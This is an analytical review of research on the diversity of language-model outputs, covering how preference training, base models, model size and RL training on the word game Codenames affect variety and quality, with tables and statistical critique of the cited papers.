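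This is good evidence that raters reward likely text, but weaker evidence that they reward it because it is familiar. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clearer text may be both more likely and more helpful. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the estimates use log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. With β at 0.1, putting 0.57 directly into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7. If the bonus instead depends on the average over a 100-token response, the exponent is only 1.06.

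Typicality bias cannot explain the whole loss of diversity either. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at successive stages of Tulu 3, a 70B model with public checkpoints. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after training to imitate example answers, and then to 10.8% after preference training. The larger fall came before any preference training, as it did in the Think line of Olmo 3. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that imitation can raise or lower diversity towards that of the target data, depending on the model and the dataset.

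### Base models against aligned ones

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) compared a 7B Llama model that had learned to summarise Reddit posts by imitation with a version that had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF version wrote better summaries, even of news articles, which were unlike its training data. But its 16 summaries of each post were much more similar to one another than the imitation-only model's, both in wording and as measured by embedding distance.

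A third measure, based on whether outputs contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on following instructions also showed none, but Kirk and colleagues suspected that their measures did not suit long outputs. They also tried a stronger KL penalty, expecting it to keep the model closer to its starting point, where outputs were varied. The penalty lowered performance, as expected, but it also lowered diversity.

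In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the 8B and 70B base models of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of each on tasks that call for unpredictable answers. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, as people often do. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing preference.

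In a game of hide and seek, the model chose a hiding place and an opponent who knew its probabilities searched the most likely one. Choosing completely at random is the best strategy and escapes about 86% of the time. The 70B base model escaped 75.5% of the time, while its post-trained versions escaped between 31% and 53%. These tests are unusually clean because the ideal distribution is known exactly, but they provide little evidence about writing.

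West and Potts compared poems from a 70B base model and two post-trained versions of it. Each model wrote five four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, and people judged random pairs for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. One post-trained poem about coffee began "Rich aroma fills the air", while the base model's most original one was about adenosine and neurotransmitters. The base model won for originality on all four topics, but it won on overall preference for only one topic and never won for pleasantness.

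People's overall preferences had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. This fits typicality bias, since a model trained on such preferences would be rewarded for pleasantness but not for originality. But the contest covered only four topics and measured originality rather than diversity. Picking the single best poem also favours a model whose quality varies a lot, and the base model's poems had the worst median rank for preference.

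Differences in response length complicate many comparisons of this kind. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) report in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that base models often write shorter responses and that several diversity measures change with length. After accounting for length, they found that post-training nearly tripled the correlation between uncertainty per token and diversity of meaning. Post-trained models usually had less uncertainty overall, but a larger share of it reflected differences in meaning.

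### Counting only good outputs

The base model's extra variety is less useful if much of it is bad. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts variety only among good outputs, and finds that post-trained models can score higher than base models on this measure.

The main test used 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task described an input and asked for any function that processes it, and each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test, however different their code looked. For 100 story prompts, a language model judged the stories' quality and similarity. The score for a pair of stories was the product of their two quality ratings and how different they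 were. Stories therefore didn't have to meet a minimum quality, but a bad story contributed little to the score.

Post-trained models scored 3.6 standard deviations below base models on story diversity alone, but 1.5 above them when the measure also counted quality. For programs, the corresponding scores were 1.5 below and 1.3 above.

The reply does not show that post-training preserves good alternatives. Among valid programs alone, Shypula and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning produced more repetitive programs than models trained by imitation, by about three standard deviations. The reinforcement-learning models scored higher on diversity overall because many more of their programs were valid. The made-up problem with four solution modes showed the same pattern.

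The score for programs also has a flaw. Shypula and colleagues count a valid program and a broken one as a diverse pair, so a model that writes few valid programs can improve its score by writing more of them, even if they all do the same thing. The story score doesn't have this flaw, and post-trained models still score higher on it.

Which model is more useful depends on how many outputs someone wants and how easily they can discard the bad ones. For example, a base model might write an acceptable story 20% of the time, with those stories spread evenly over 50 premises, while a post-trained model does so 90% of the time but uses only five premises.

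| Stories sampled | Acceptable premises, base model | Acceptable premises, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 26 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 5.0 |

The post-trained model is better for someone who will read only five stories. The base model overtakes it at 27 samples, and by 100 samples the base model has supplied more than three times as many acceptable premises. But someone has to reject about 80 bad stories to find them. A program can easily filter code this way, but stories need a reader or a trustworthy judge. West and Potts's contest for the most original poem rewards rare successes, while Shypula and colleagues' average over pairs of outputs rewards reliability, so both papers can be right.

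### When reasoning helps creative tasks

Training for accuracy can narrow a model's range, but models trained to reason often write well. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models on tasks that included storytelling and generating ideas. A language model scored each response for usefulness (for a story, mainly coherence), originality and surprise. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, averaged 77.9 out of 100 for stories, compared with 48.8 for Qwen2.5-32B, an earlier model of the same size from the same developer. For ideas, QwQ-32B averaged 45.5 and Qwen2.5-32B averaged 25.7.

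All three parts of the story score rose: usefulness from 48.6 to 78.7, originality from 63.4 to 83.3, and surprise from 34.3 to 71.2. This is plausibly because a surprising plot still has to make sense, and working it out in advance helps with that. But the two models differ in more than reasoning, and Gemma3-27B, a non-reasoning model, scored 75.2. The judge also marked each response separately, so a model could score highly by writing the same excellent story every time.

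Zhang and colleagues compared ways of prompting the same models and measured how much the responses varied. Asking a model to think step by step before writing raised the average diversity of jokes from 30.0% to 39.9%. Diversity rose only from 11.4% to 12.2% for poems and from 22.2% to 23.2% for stories.

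## Are larger models less diverse than smaller ones?

Larger released models often give less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family, but not in every family or on every task. This is weak evidence about size itself, because developers train small and large models differently and a small model's mistakes can look like variety.

### Distinct answers to open-ended prompts

*NoveltyBench* has 1,100 prompts with many acceptable answers, such as requests for a riddle or the name of an African capital. Most come from real conversations with ChatGPT. Twenty post-trained models answered each prompt ten times at temperature 1. A classifier then grouped the answers, treating two as the same if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other. For example, two stories that differ only in their characters' names count as the same answer. The classifier agreed with human labels on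 79% of test pairs.

A second score, utility, also takes account of quality. It is

[0.2 / (1 − 0.8¹⁰)] × Σ 0.8^(i−1) × uᵢ,

where uᵢ is the quality of the i-th answer on a scale from 1 to 10, as rated by another model, or zero if the answer repeats an earlier one. The factor of 0.8 represents a user who has an 80% chance of asking for another answer each time.

| Size | Model | Utility | Distinct answers in 10 |
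|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Gemma 2 | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| 9B | Gemma 2 | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| 27B | Gemma 2 | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| 1B | Llama 3.2 | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| 3B | Llama 3.2 | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| 70B | Llama 3.3 | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| 405B | Llama 3.1 | 3.39 | 3.20 |

Among the Gemma models, the smallest gave the most distinct answers and had the highest utility. The smallest Llama model, with 1B parameters, gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models but had the lowest utility in its family, where the 8B model had the highest. The 1B model gave 2.7 times as many distinct answers as the 70B model but had slightly lower utility, so its individual answers must have been much worse.

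The Llama models also come from three releases, which may explain why the 405B model gave more varied answers than the 70B one. When two sizes came from the same release, the larger model gave fewer distinct answers (3.20 against 5.24 in Llama 3.1, and 5.10 against 6.74 in Llama 3.2).

The ranking by utility depends on how many answers the user wants. If only the first answer counts, the larger models do better. Their advantage shrinks as the user becomes more likely to ask for another, because more of their later answers are repeats.

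### Counting only successful outputs

Tests with a clear standard of success can show whether small models' extra variety is just errors. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for molecules with a stated property, such as the ability to cross the blood–brain barrier. The models wrote each molecule as text in a standard chemical notation. Software checked whether the molecule was chemically valid and predicted whether it had the property. Each model did five runs per task, writing 100 molecules per run at temperature 1.

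The strictest score is the share of outputs that were successful, absent from a reference collection of known molecules, and not repeats of one another. Averaged over four tasks, it fell from 0.394 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.126 for Llama 3.1 70B. In the older Llama 3 models, it fell from 0.556 to 0.205.

Llama 3.1 70B succeeded more often on these tasks than the 8B model, with an average success rate of 97% compared with 76%, but it kept writing the same molecules. When the task was to write a molecule that is easy to synthesise, all of the 70B model's outputs succeeded, but only about six in every 100 were different. The 8B model succeeded 86% of the time and wrote about 32 new, successful molecules per 100 outputs.

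This is the best evidence here that a larger model can offer fewer good alternatives, because the 70B model produced fewer distinct correct outputs despite being more accurate. The number of distinct correct outputs normally grows with accuracy, as in the made-up problem with four solution modes, so this measure favours the more accurate model.

The pattern did not hold on every task, however. Tao and colleagues also asked for molecules with a particular LogP, a measure of how much more readily a molecule dissolves in oil than in water. These are the results for Llama 3.1:

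| Target LogP | Success rate: 8B | 70B | New, successful and not repeated: 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 36% | 4% | 0.132 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 77% | 93% | 0.218 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 14% | 68% | 0.134 | 0.362 |
| 5 | 10% | 14% | 0.098 | 0.092 |

At a target of 3, the 70B model was far more accurate than the 8B model and also repeated itself less. 63% of its valid molecules were distinct, compared with 53% for the 8B model. Which of the two models is more diverse can change with the requested property. Tao and colleagues' conclusion that increasing scale makes models better at meeting constraints but reduces exploration is therefore too general, although it fits their four main tasks.

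### When a small model overtakes a large one

A small model can also catch up with a larger one on problems with a single right answer if it has enough attempts. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. The larger models were more accurate with one attempt, but the 4B model overtook the 8B model in pass@k from about k = 32, and could overtake the 14B model near k = 200.

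As with the crossovers after reinforcement learning, this means the smaller model was more likely to solve some problems and less likely to solve others. The difference may come from only a few problems, because each competition has 30, so solving one more adds more than three percentage points.

Lucky guesses are also a bigger concern at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 200 random guesses would include the right one 18% of the time. Models don't guess at random, but a model with more scattered answers is more likely to get one right by luck.

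The smaller models gave more varied answers. Over 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the 1.7B model gave about 37 different final answers and the 14B model about 30. At most one answer to each problem can be right, so nearly all of this variety consists of errors, though Xu and colleagues take it as confirmation that small models use more varied strategies. The smaller models' wording was also more varied on both of their measures, but by a smaller margin, and wording is a poor guide to strategy.

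Their explanation starts from distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger model's predictions. They treat the small model as the large one with a fixed change to its parameters. Raising the temperature instead adds separate randomness at every token. If each token has at least a probability p of leaving a given path, the chance of staying on it for t tokens is at most (1 − p)ᵗ. With p = 0.01, that is under 1% after 500 tokens. They argue that this randomness makes early and late steps less consistent with each other. A change in the parameters affects every step together, so the model can follow a different but coherent line of reasoning.

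This could explain why a small model reasons differently from a large one, but not why the small model's own attempts differ from one another, since those all come from the same parameters. Xu and colleagues treat the change in parameters as random in their proof, although they acknowledge that it is fixed for any particular small model.

It is also unclear whether distillation applies to the models they compared. By their account, Qwen3's developers distilled the models of 14B parameters or fewer in the final stages of training, but the pass@k comparison uses "Qwen3 Base" models. If these were only pre-trained, neither that distillation nor post-training can explain the crossover. That would make the result more interesting, because it would be stronger evidence that size itself has an effect.

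### Small models as a source of training samples

Xu and colleagues used this finding to change how GRPO collects its samples. Their method, S2L-PO (small-to-large policy optimisation), trains only the large model, but a small model writes all the answers in each group at the start of training. The large model's share of the answers then rises steadily to 100% at the halfway point, and the rest of the run is ordinary GRPO.

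| Large model | Small model | AIME 2024: GRPO → S2L-PO | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | 1.7B | 15.0% → 23.8% | 12.1% → 22.5% | 57.3% → 61.5% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 4B | 18.0% → 24.4% | 12.9% → 14.6% | 58.7% → 62.7% |
| InternLM2.5, 7B | 1.8B | 0.1% → 4.6% | 0.1% → 3.5% | 18.6% → 22.6% |

The handover matters, because when the small model wrote the samples throughout, accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off and fell. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the growing gap between the two models, since only the large one changes during training. Accuracy also fell late in the run when the large model trained on its own samples at a temperature of 1.5.

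In a control experiment, the researchers tested whether diversity caused the gains by filtering the 1.7B model's samples until their diversity scores matched the 8B model's. Accuracy dropped to 14.7% on AIME 2024 and 12.0% on AIME 2025, no better than ordinary GRPO, so the benefit did not come simply from using another model's text.

But the useful diversity may have included errors. GRPO needs groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and a weaker model will produce more of these on problems that the large model nearly always solves. Filtering out varied samples could easily remove these mixed groups. The results also concern the trained model's accuracy, so they don't show that its own outputs became more varied.

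### Novelty in code

*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-Instruct models from 1.5B to 72B on whether their programs are both correct and unusual. The benchmark has 1,308 tasks that combine code from different areas of programming, and 551 that forbid the usual technique, such as binary search. As the models grew, more of their programs passed the tests, but novelty fell or levelled off. Wang and colleagues call this "convergence-by-scaling". The overall creativity score, which multiplies correctness by novelty, still rose with size, mainly because more programs worked.

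Novelty here is the distance between a program and a reference solution, measured by embeddings and by runs of four characters. On the combination tasks, the references are the programs the task was built from. On the others, the reference is a solution written without the restriction. The score doesn't measure diversity, because it doesn't compare several programs by the same model for the same task. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.1, where repeated samples would be nearly identical.

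The same objection applies to measuring how similar a model's outputs are in meaning to its training text. This can show whether larger models produce text that is less similar to their training text, but not whether ten answers to one prompt differ from one another.

The novelty average also includes programs that don't work, which were the great majority for the smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B passed only 9.2% of the combination tasks and 4.1% of the restricted ones. Dividing its creativity score by its pass rate gives the average novelty of its working programs. Including failed programs raised the average from 0.36 to 0.47 on the restricted tasks but lowered it from 1.82 to 1.56 on the combination tasks. The trend with size could therefore have looked quite different if Wang and colleagues had plotted only working programs.

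### Families that do not follow the pattern

The trend is weaker when models list their answers instead of giving them one at a time. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested 18 open models on prompts from *NoveltyBench*. They asked each model to list every answer it could, and repeated the request until they had 50 answers per prompt. They then sorted and rated the answers with *NoveltyBench*'s methods. Their score, diversity coverage, adds up the quality of the different answers and divides by the total for 50 different answers of top quality.

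| Family | Sizes | Different answers in 50 | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 42.6, 33.8, 29.4, 30.4 | 23.8%, 22.3%, 21.8%, 23.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 31.5, 31.9, 33.9, 29.2 | 18.7%, 19.6%, 23.4%, 22.2% |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B | 20.8, 17.7, 18.9, 16.4 | 9.7%, 10.2%, 11.5%, 12.0% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | 31.4, 25.5, 25.0, 26.0, 29.7 | 16.7%, 16.4%, 17.5%, 17.2% , 20.4% |

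*Results on 200 prompts from real conversations.*

Coverage rises with size in Llama, peaks at 12B in Gemma, and is highest in the smallest and largest Olmo models. The smallest Olmo model narrowly beat all the others by producing more answers. Its answers averaged 3.0 for quality, compared with 4.3 for the 32B version, so the larger model is better for someone who wants only a few good answers.

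Mid-sized models came first on two other sets of questions, Qwen3-14B on one and Llama 3.1 8B on the other. The best size also depends on the prompt. Picking the best model for each prompt would have raised coverage from 23.8% to 33.0%. Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict the best model, and its picks reached 26.3% coverage.

The 1B Llama model was the most varied in *NoveltyBench*, but here only the other Llama models gave fewer different answers than it did. This is probably because the models here wrote their answers as lists. Each model has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, so a model with a narrow distribution can compensate by following the instruction well.

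He and colleagues, whose creativity benchmark showed large gains for a reasoning model, also found no steady trend with size. The combined creativity scores of Qwen2.5 models were 31.9 at 7B, 35.0 at 14B, 35.4 at 32B and 35.3 at 72B. These averages hide opposite movements in originality, which for questions and code is a count of the different correct answers:

| Qwen2.5 model | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: originality | Code: accuracy | Code: originality |
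|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 52.8 | 13.9 | 22.7 | 30.0 |
| 14B | 67.6 | 13.1 | 43.9 | 36.8 |
| 32B | 66.7 | 6.2 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| 72B | 75.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 | 43.4 |

Neither trend shows much about how model size affects the diversity of good answers. The larger models wrote more correct programs, which alone could raise the number of different ones. On trivia, originality fell even though accuracy rose, so a lack of correct answers cannot explain the drop. But a trivia question usually has one right answer, so the different answers are mostly different phrasings of it.

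### Is size the cause?

The comparisons differ a lot in what they rule out.

| Comparison | Are the sizes from one generation of models? | What happens to wrong or poor outputs? | Does it compare samples for the same prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NoveltyBench* | Gemma yes, Llama mixed | Included in the count, penalised in utility | Yes, 10 |
| Tao and colleagues | Yes | Excluded from the main score | Yes, 100 |
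| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Excluded from pass@k, included in the count of answers | Yes, 64 for the count |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Included in novelty | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, except Llama | Given less weight | Yes, 50 |
| He and colleagues | Yes | Excluded for trivia and code | For trivia and code |

Tao and colleagues handle errors best, and their main result shows that errors aren't the whole explanation. But comparing two models of different sizes from the same generation doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the developer may have trained the models differently.

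Post-training is the most serious problem, since nearly all these models have been through it. It can greatly change diversity even when size stays the same. In West and Potts's game of hide and seek, for example, a 70B base model escaped far more often than post-trained versions of the same size. If developers post-train their largest models for longer or on different data, that alone could make those models less diverse.

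Better pre-training may not explain all the narrowing. Pre-training teaches a model to match the probabilities of human text. A small model does this less well and gives some probability to text that nobody would write, so a larger model could be less varied because it makes fewer mistakes. But as it gets closer to human text, its variety should approach that of human writers, not fall below it. In *NoveltyBench*, eight of the researchers gave more varied answers than most of the models, even though they all worked or studied at the same institution. Something else probably narrowed the models further, and post-training is the obvious candidate.

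Distillation also makes the comparison harder. Like the Qwen3 models, the smallest Llama and Gemma models in *NoveltyBench* were trained with distillation. A small model that learns from a larger one's probabilities may skip some of the reinforcement learning the larger one went through. But imitating a larger model's text can also greatly reduce a model's diversity, as it did in the Think line of Olmo 3. We therefore can't assume that distillation makes small models look more diverse than they otherwise would.

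Even with a better definition of variety, differences in training can obscure the effect of size. On ModeBench, for example, d'Aliberti and colleagues compare frontier and small models that were trained differently. To isolate size, researchers need to give models of several sizes the same training and measure each one before and after, as one experiment did with 1.7B, 4B and 8B models on the word game Codenames. Even then, the starting models may differ in more than size.

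## What happened when 1.7B, 4B and 8B models were trained on the same word game?

In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on the word game Codenames and concluded that the direction of the precision-diversity trade-off "flips with scale". They report that the 1.7B and 4B models became better at reasoning but less creative, while the 8B model became more creative and slightly worse at reasoning. The models changed in different ways, but the evidence for a reversal is weak. Most of the changes in reasoning are small enough to be due to chance, and only one of the 23 creativity measures compares different outputs for the same prompt.

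### A game with a checkable score

In the board game, one player sees which words on the table belong to their team and gives a one-word clue that links as many of them as possible. Teammates, who can't see which words are theirs, then guess. Deshpande and colleagues simplified the board to target and non-target words and split the game into single turns, so in each training example the model either gives a clue or guesses from one.

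One example board in the paper has the targets REFRACT and LENS and the non-targets TAIL and SING, so OPTICS would be a good clue. The example of the guessing task has BLADE, FEEL, GARDEN and LOSS on the board, the clue FROND and a limit of two guesses. The right answers are presumably BLADE and GARDEN.

Both tasks use the same reward:

(targets guessed / all targets) − (non-targets guessed / all non-targets) − (guesses not on the board / all guesses).

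For the board with REFRACT and LENS, some possible results are:

| Guesses | Reward |
|---|---|
| REFRACT, LENS | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |
| LENS | 0.5 − 0 − 0 = 0.5 |
| LENS, TAIL | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0 |
| LENS, GLASS | 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0 |

When the model in training gives the clue, Gemini 2.5 Flash does the guessing. Training never changes this judge. The clue-giver also lists the targets its clue is meant for, and the judge gets one guess per listed target, so a clue meant only for LENS can score at most 0.5. A response that breaks the rules, such as by giving a clue that is already on the board, scores −1.

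As is usual in RLVR, the reward has no term for variety, so it does not directly encourage a model of any size to vary its clues, even though the game calls for some imagination. The clues OPTICS and PRISM would both earn 1 if the judge found both targets. Half of the examples are guessing tasks, which have only one best set of answers.

### The boards and the training

The researchers wrote 50 topics, then used Claude Opus to extend the list to about 1,000 and generate ten common and ten rare words for each. For *ocean*, the common words included *tide* and *wave*, and the rare ones *pelagic* and *benthic*. Each board combines two topics, and the target topic serves as the clue in the guessing task. The boards get harder during training as rare words replace common ones among the targets. On the hardest boards, about half of the targets come from the non-target topic, so a clue that linked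 all the targets would probably also fit words that aren't targets.

All three models trained on 3,680 examples twice, in 230 updates of 32 examples each, with 32 responses per example. The training used DAPO, a version of GRPO, with no KL penalty. DAPO has the looser 28% limit on rewarded tokens that raised entropy in Jin and colleagues' experiments, so the training already had one protection against narrowing.

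DAPO also discards any group of responses that all earned the same reward, then samples more examples to replace it. A stronger model will probably get every response right on more of the easy boards, so more of those groups would be discarded. The three models may therefore have learned from different boards, even though they had the same dataset and settings.

### The creativity results

Deshpande and colleagues gave each model ten creativity tests before and after training. In the word-divergence test, for example, a model lists ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The researchers sampled 100 lists from each model and divided the number of distinct words by the total of 1,000.

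| Test and measure | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word divergence: different words across 100 lists | 0.201 → 0.101 | 0.158 → 0.106 | 0.259 → 0.283 |
| Word divergence: spread of meaning within a list | 0.552 → 0.542 | 0.538 → 0.528 | 0.584 → 0.589 |
| Short stories: spread of meaning within a story | 0.746 → 0.743 | 0.754 → 0.757 | 0.759 → 0.761 |
| Short stories: variety of words within a story | 54.5 → 54.0 | 64.9 → 66.8 | 73.1 → 76.3 |
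| Five uses for an object: creativity | 2.50 → 2.50 | 2.86 → 2.93 | 3.37 → 3.35 |
| Five uses for an object: coherence | 4.57 → 4.74 | 4.87 → 4.72 | 4.88 → 4.90 |
| Short stories: creativity | 2.28 → 2.15 | 2.67 → 2.67 | 2.67 → 2.86 |
| Short stories: coherence | 4.06 → 4.09 | 4.44 → 4.26 | 4.70 → 4.77 |
| Long stories: creativity, out of 100 | 31.4 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 39.6 | 48.2 → 48.8 |
| One word that links three others: accuracy | 5.5% → 5.9% | 11.4% → 12.5% | 34.3% → 35.1% |
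| Connections puzzles: fully solved | 11.5% → 11.7% | 29.9% → 27.6% | 50.8% → 47.2% |
| Connections puzzles: groups found | 30.0% → 32.2% | 50.4% → 48.9% | 67.9% → 65.1% |
| Everyday problems: efficiency of solution | 3.35 → 3.49 | 4.11 → 4.16 | 4.36 → 4.37 |
| Everyday problems: feasibility of solution | 2.86 → 2.97 | 2.72 → 2.75 | 2.93 → 2.94 |
| Cartoon captions: matching to the cartoon | 40.6% → 43.3% | 53.6% → 53.9% | 57.1% → 59.6% |
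| Cartoon captions: explaining the joke | 2.09 → 2.19 | 2.49 → 2.55 | 2.78 → 2.85 |
| Metaphors: supplying a literal word | 35.4% → 36.5% | 44.2% → 45.9% | 46.5% → 47.8% |
| Metaphors: choosing a literal word | 60.8% → 60.5% | 54.2% → 57.6% | 55.0% → 56.6% |
| Metaphors: choosing a paraphrase | 42.0% → 42.2% | 50.4% → 49.0% | 52.8% → 54.4% |
| Metaphors: the same, with the metaphor marked | 41.8% → 41.9% | 55.2% → 54.9% | 57.2% → 57.4% |
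| Rating words, non-sensory: agreement with people | 0.561 → 0.555 | 0.483 → 0.457 | 0.490 → 0.499 |
| Rating words, sensory: agreement with people | 0.414 → 0.433 | 0.584 → 0.594 | 0.606 → 0.613 |
| Rating words, movement: agreement with people | 0.420 → 0.410 | 0.531 → 0.526 | 0.510 → 0.535 |

*Scores before → after training. Except for long stories, a language model scored creativity, coherence, solutions and explanations from 1 to 5.*

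The 8B model improved on 20 of the 23 measures. The smaller models also improved on more measures than they got worse on. The 1.7B model improved on 14 and the 4B model on 12, with one tie each. On several tests the smallest model gained the most. The efficiency of its solutions to everyday problems rose by 0.14 points, compared with 0.02 for the 8B model, and it matched 71 more captions out of 2,691, compared with 66 more for the 8B model. Better reasoning doesn't seem to have come with a general loss of creativity.

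Many of the 8B model's gains are also tiny. On a test that asks for one word linking three others, which is among the tests most like Codenames, it solved two more items out of 271. On one metaphor test it got three more questions right out of 1,492. The consistency of the gains is more impressive than their size. The 8B model improved on eight measures where the 1.7B model did not, and the 1.7B model improved on two where the 8B model did not. If each measure were an independent coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur 11% of the time. Against the 4B model the split is nine to one, and the corresponding figure is 2%. But the measures aren't independent, since several come from the same test and some from the same responses.

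After training, the 8B model did worse at Connections, a puzzle that resembles Codenames and asks players to sort 16 words into four groups. Deshpande and colleagues attribute the decline to overthinking. They say the model did worse because it more often broke the rule that each word belongs to one group, with 17 violations after training and seven before. But the trained model solved 23 fewer puzzles out of 652, so if those counts cover the whole test, the ten extra violations explain less than half of the decline. With thinking switched off, the trained and untrained models both solved 27.3% of the puzzles.

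The paper names Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge for all the creativity tests, but several of the printed judging prompts name Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it's unclear which model scored the responses. Gemini also rewarded clues during training, so if it graded the stories too, some of the gains might reflect its preferences. That would apply to all three sizes, so it wouldn't by itself create a difference between them.

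### Which measures are about diversity?

Only the first five rows of the table relate closely to diversity, and the fifth is included because the judge had to consider how varied the five uses were. Of these five measures, the 1.7B model improved on none, the 4B model on three and the 8B model on four. Of the other 18, which measure quality or accuracy, the 1.7B model improved on 14, the 4B model on nine and the 8B model on 16. The smallest model's loss is therefore mainly in divergent thinking.

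Four of the five metrics measure variety within a single response, so a model could score well on them by writing the same wide-ranging list or story every time. Only the vocabulary count in the first row compares responses with each other, and the 100 lists it covers all answer the same prompt.

On that prompt, the change in the small models is dramatic. The 1.7B model went from 201 different words to 101 and the 4B model from 158 to 106, while the 8B model went from 259 to 283. We can estimate roughly how much of this is sampling noise. If the words were independent draws, the standard deviation of a count of different words could not exceed the square root of its expected value. The falls of 100 and 52 words would then be at least 5.8 and 3.2 standard errors, too large to be luck in sampling. The rise of 24 words is about the same as the largest possible standard error, 23, so it could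 be noise. (Words in the same list do depend on each other, which makes this only a rough guide.)

The 1.7B and 4B models lost variety and the 8B model didn't, at least on this prompt. This is a real difference, but a weaker result than a reversal. Some of the lost variety may have been errors, because the test allows only nouns and forbids proper nouns and technical terms, and the vocabulary count doesn't appear to exclude words that break these rules.

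Deshpande and colleagues looked for the cause in response length and token entropy. The last row below shows the product of the two, a rough measure of the total uncertainty over a response.

| After training, as a multiple of before | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 2.45 | 1.52 | 1.36 |
| Token entropy | 1.07 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| Length × token entropy | 2.62 | 1.05 | 1.40 |

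Deshpande and colleagues point out that token entropy tends to fall as a text gets longer, and argue that the 1.7B model's small rise in entropy was outweighed by its much longer responses. This explanation is not convincing, because total uncertainty rose most in the model that lost half of its vocabulary. The entropy figures include the thinking before the answer, and a model can reach the same ten words through many lines of thought. Wu and colleagues, whom they cite for the trade-off, also found that token entropy rose while answer entropy fell. Perhaps the longer thinking made the small model return more reliably to the words it used most.

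### The reasoning results

The reasoning tests included AIME, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options. Each model answered every question once, at temperature 0.6. The number of correct answers can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Test | Questions | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 13 → 17 (43% → 57%) | 20 → 21 (67% → 70%) | 24 → 20 (80% → 67%) |
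| AIME 2025 | 30 | 8 → 10 (27% → 33%) | 17 → 19 (57% → 63%) | 22 → 22 (73% → 73%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 82 → 93 (41% → 47%) | 104 → 108 (53% → 55%) | 121 → 117 (61% → 59%) |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,162 → 1,177 (88% → 89%) | 1,244 → 1,242 (94% → 94%) | 1,254 → 1,253 (95% → 95%) |

The experiment measured precision and diversity on different tasks, so its "trade-off" is between scores on reasoning tests and scores on creativity tests. The reasoning tests used one answer per question, which is enough to estimate pass@1 but not coverage or the variety of the model's mathematical solutions. Codenames would have allowed a more direct test, because several clues can succeed on the same board. The researchers could have sampled 100 clues per board and measured correct-mode diversity among the successful ones.

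### Could the reasoning changes be chance?

The two largest changes, on AIME 2024, are four problems each. Suppose the trained 8B model failed four problems that it had solved before and solved no new ones. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen 12.5% of the time (2 × ½⁴). If it lost six problems and gained two, the figure would be 29%. Both are above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that AIME is small and that these results should be treated with caution, but in their abstract they present the change of direction as a finding.

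GPQA-Diamond has more questions (198), but scores on it changed less. The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/198), where p is the share of correct answers. At p = 0.5 this is 3.6 percentage points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points. The 1.7B model's gain of 5.6 points is 1.1 standard errors, and the 2-point changes in the other models are 0.4. Using the same questions before and after training should reduce the noise somewhat, but calculating the reduction would require the results for each question.

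A reversal is a difference between the models' changes, so it's fairer to compare those changes directly and use all four tests. With equal weight on each test, the 1.7B model's changes exceed the 8B model's by about 1.9 standard errors, just under the usual threshold of 1.96. The 4B model's changes exceed the 8B model's by only about 1.0 standard errors. Overall, the results lean towards the claim, but there is very little evidence that the direction changes between 4B and 8B, where Deshpande and colleagues place the reversal.

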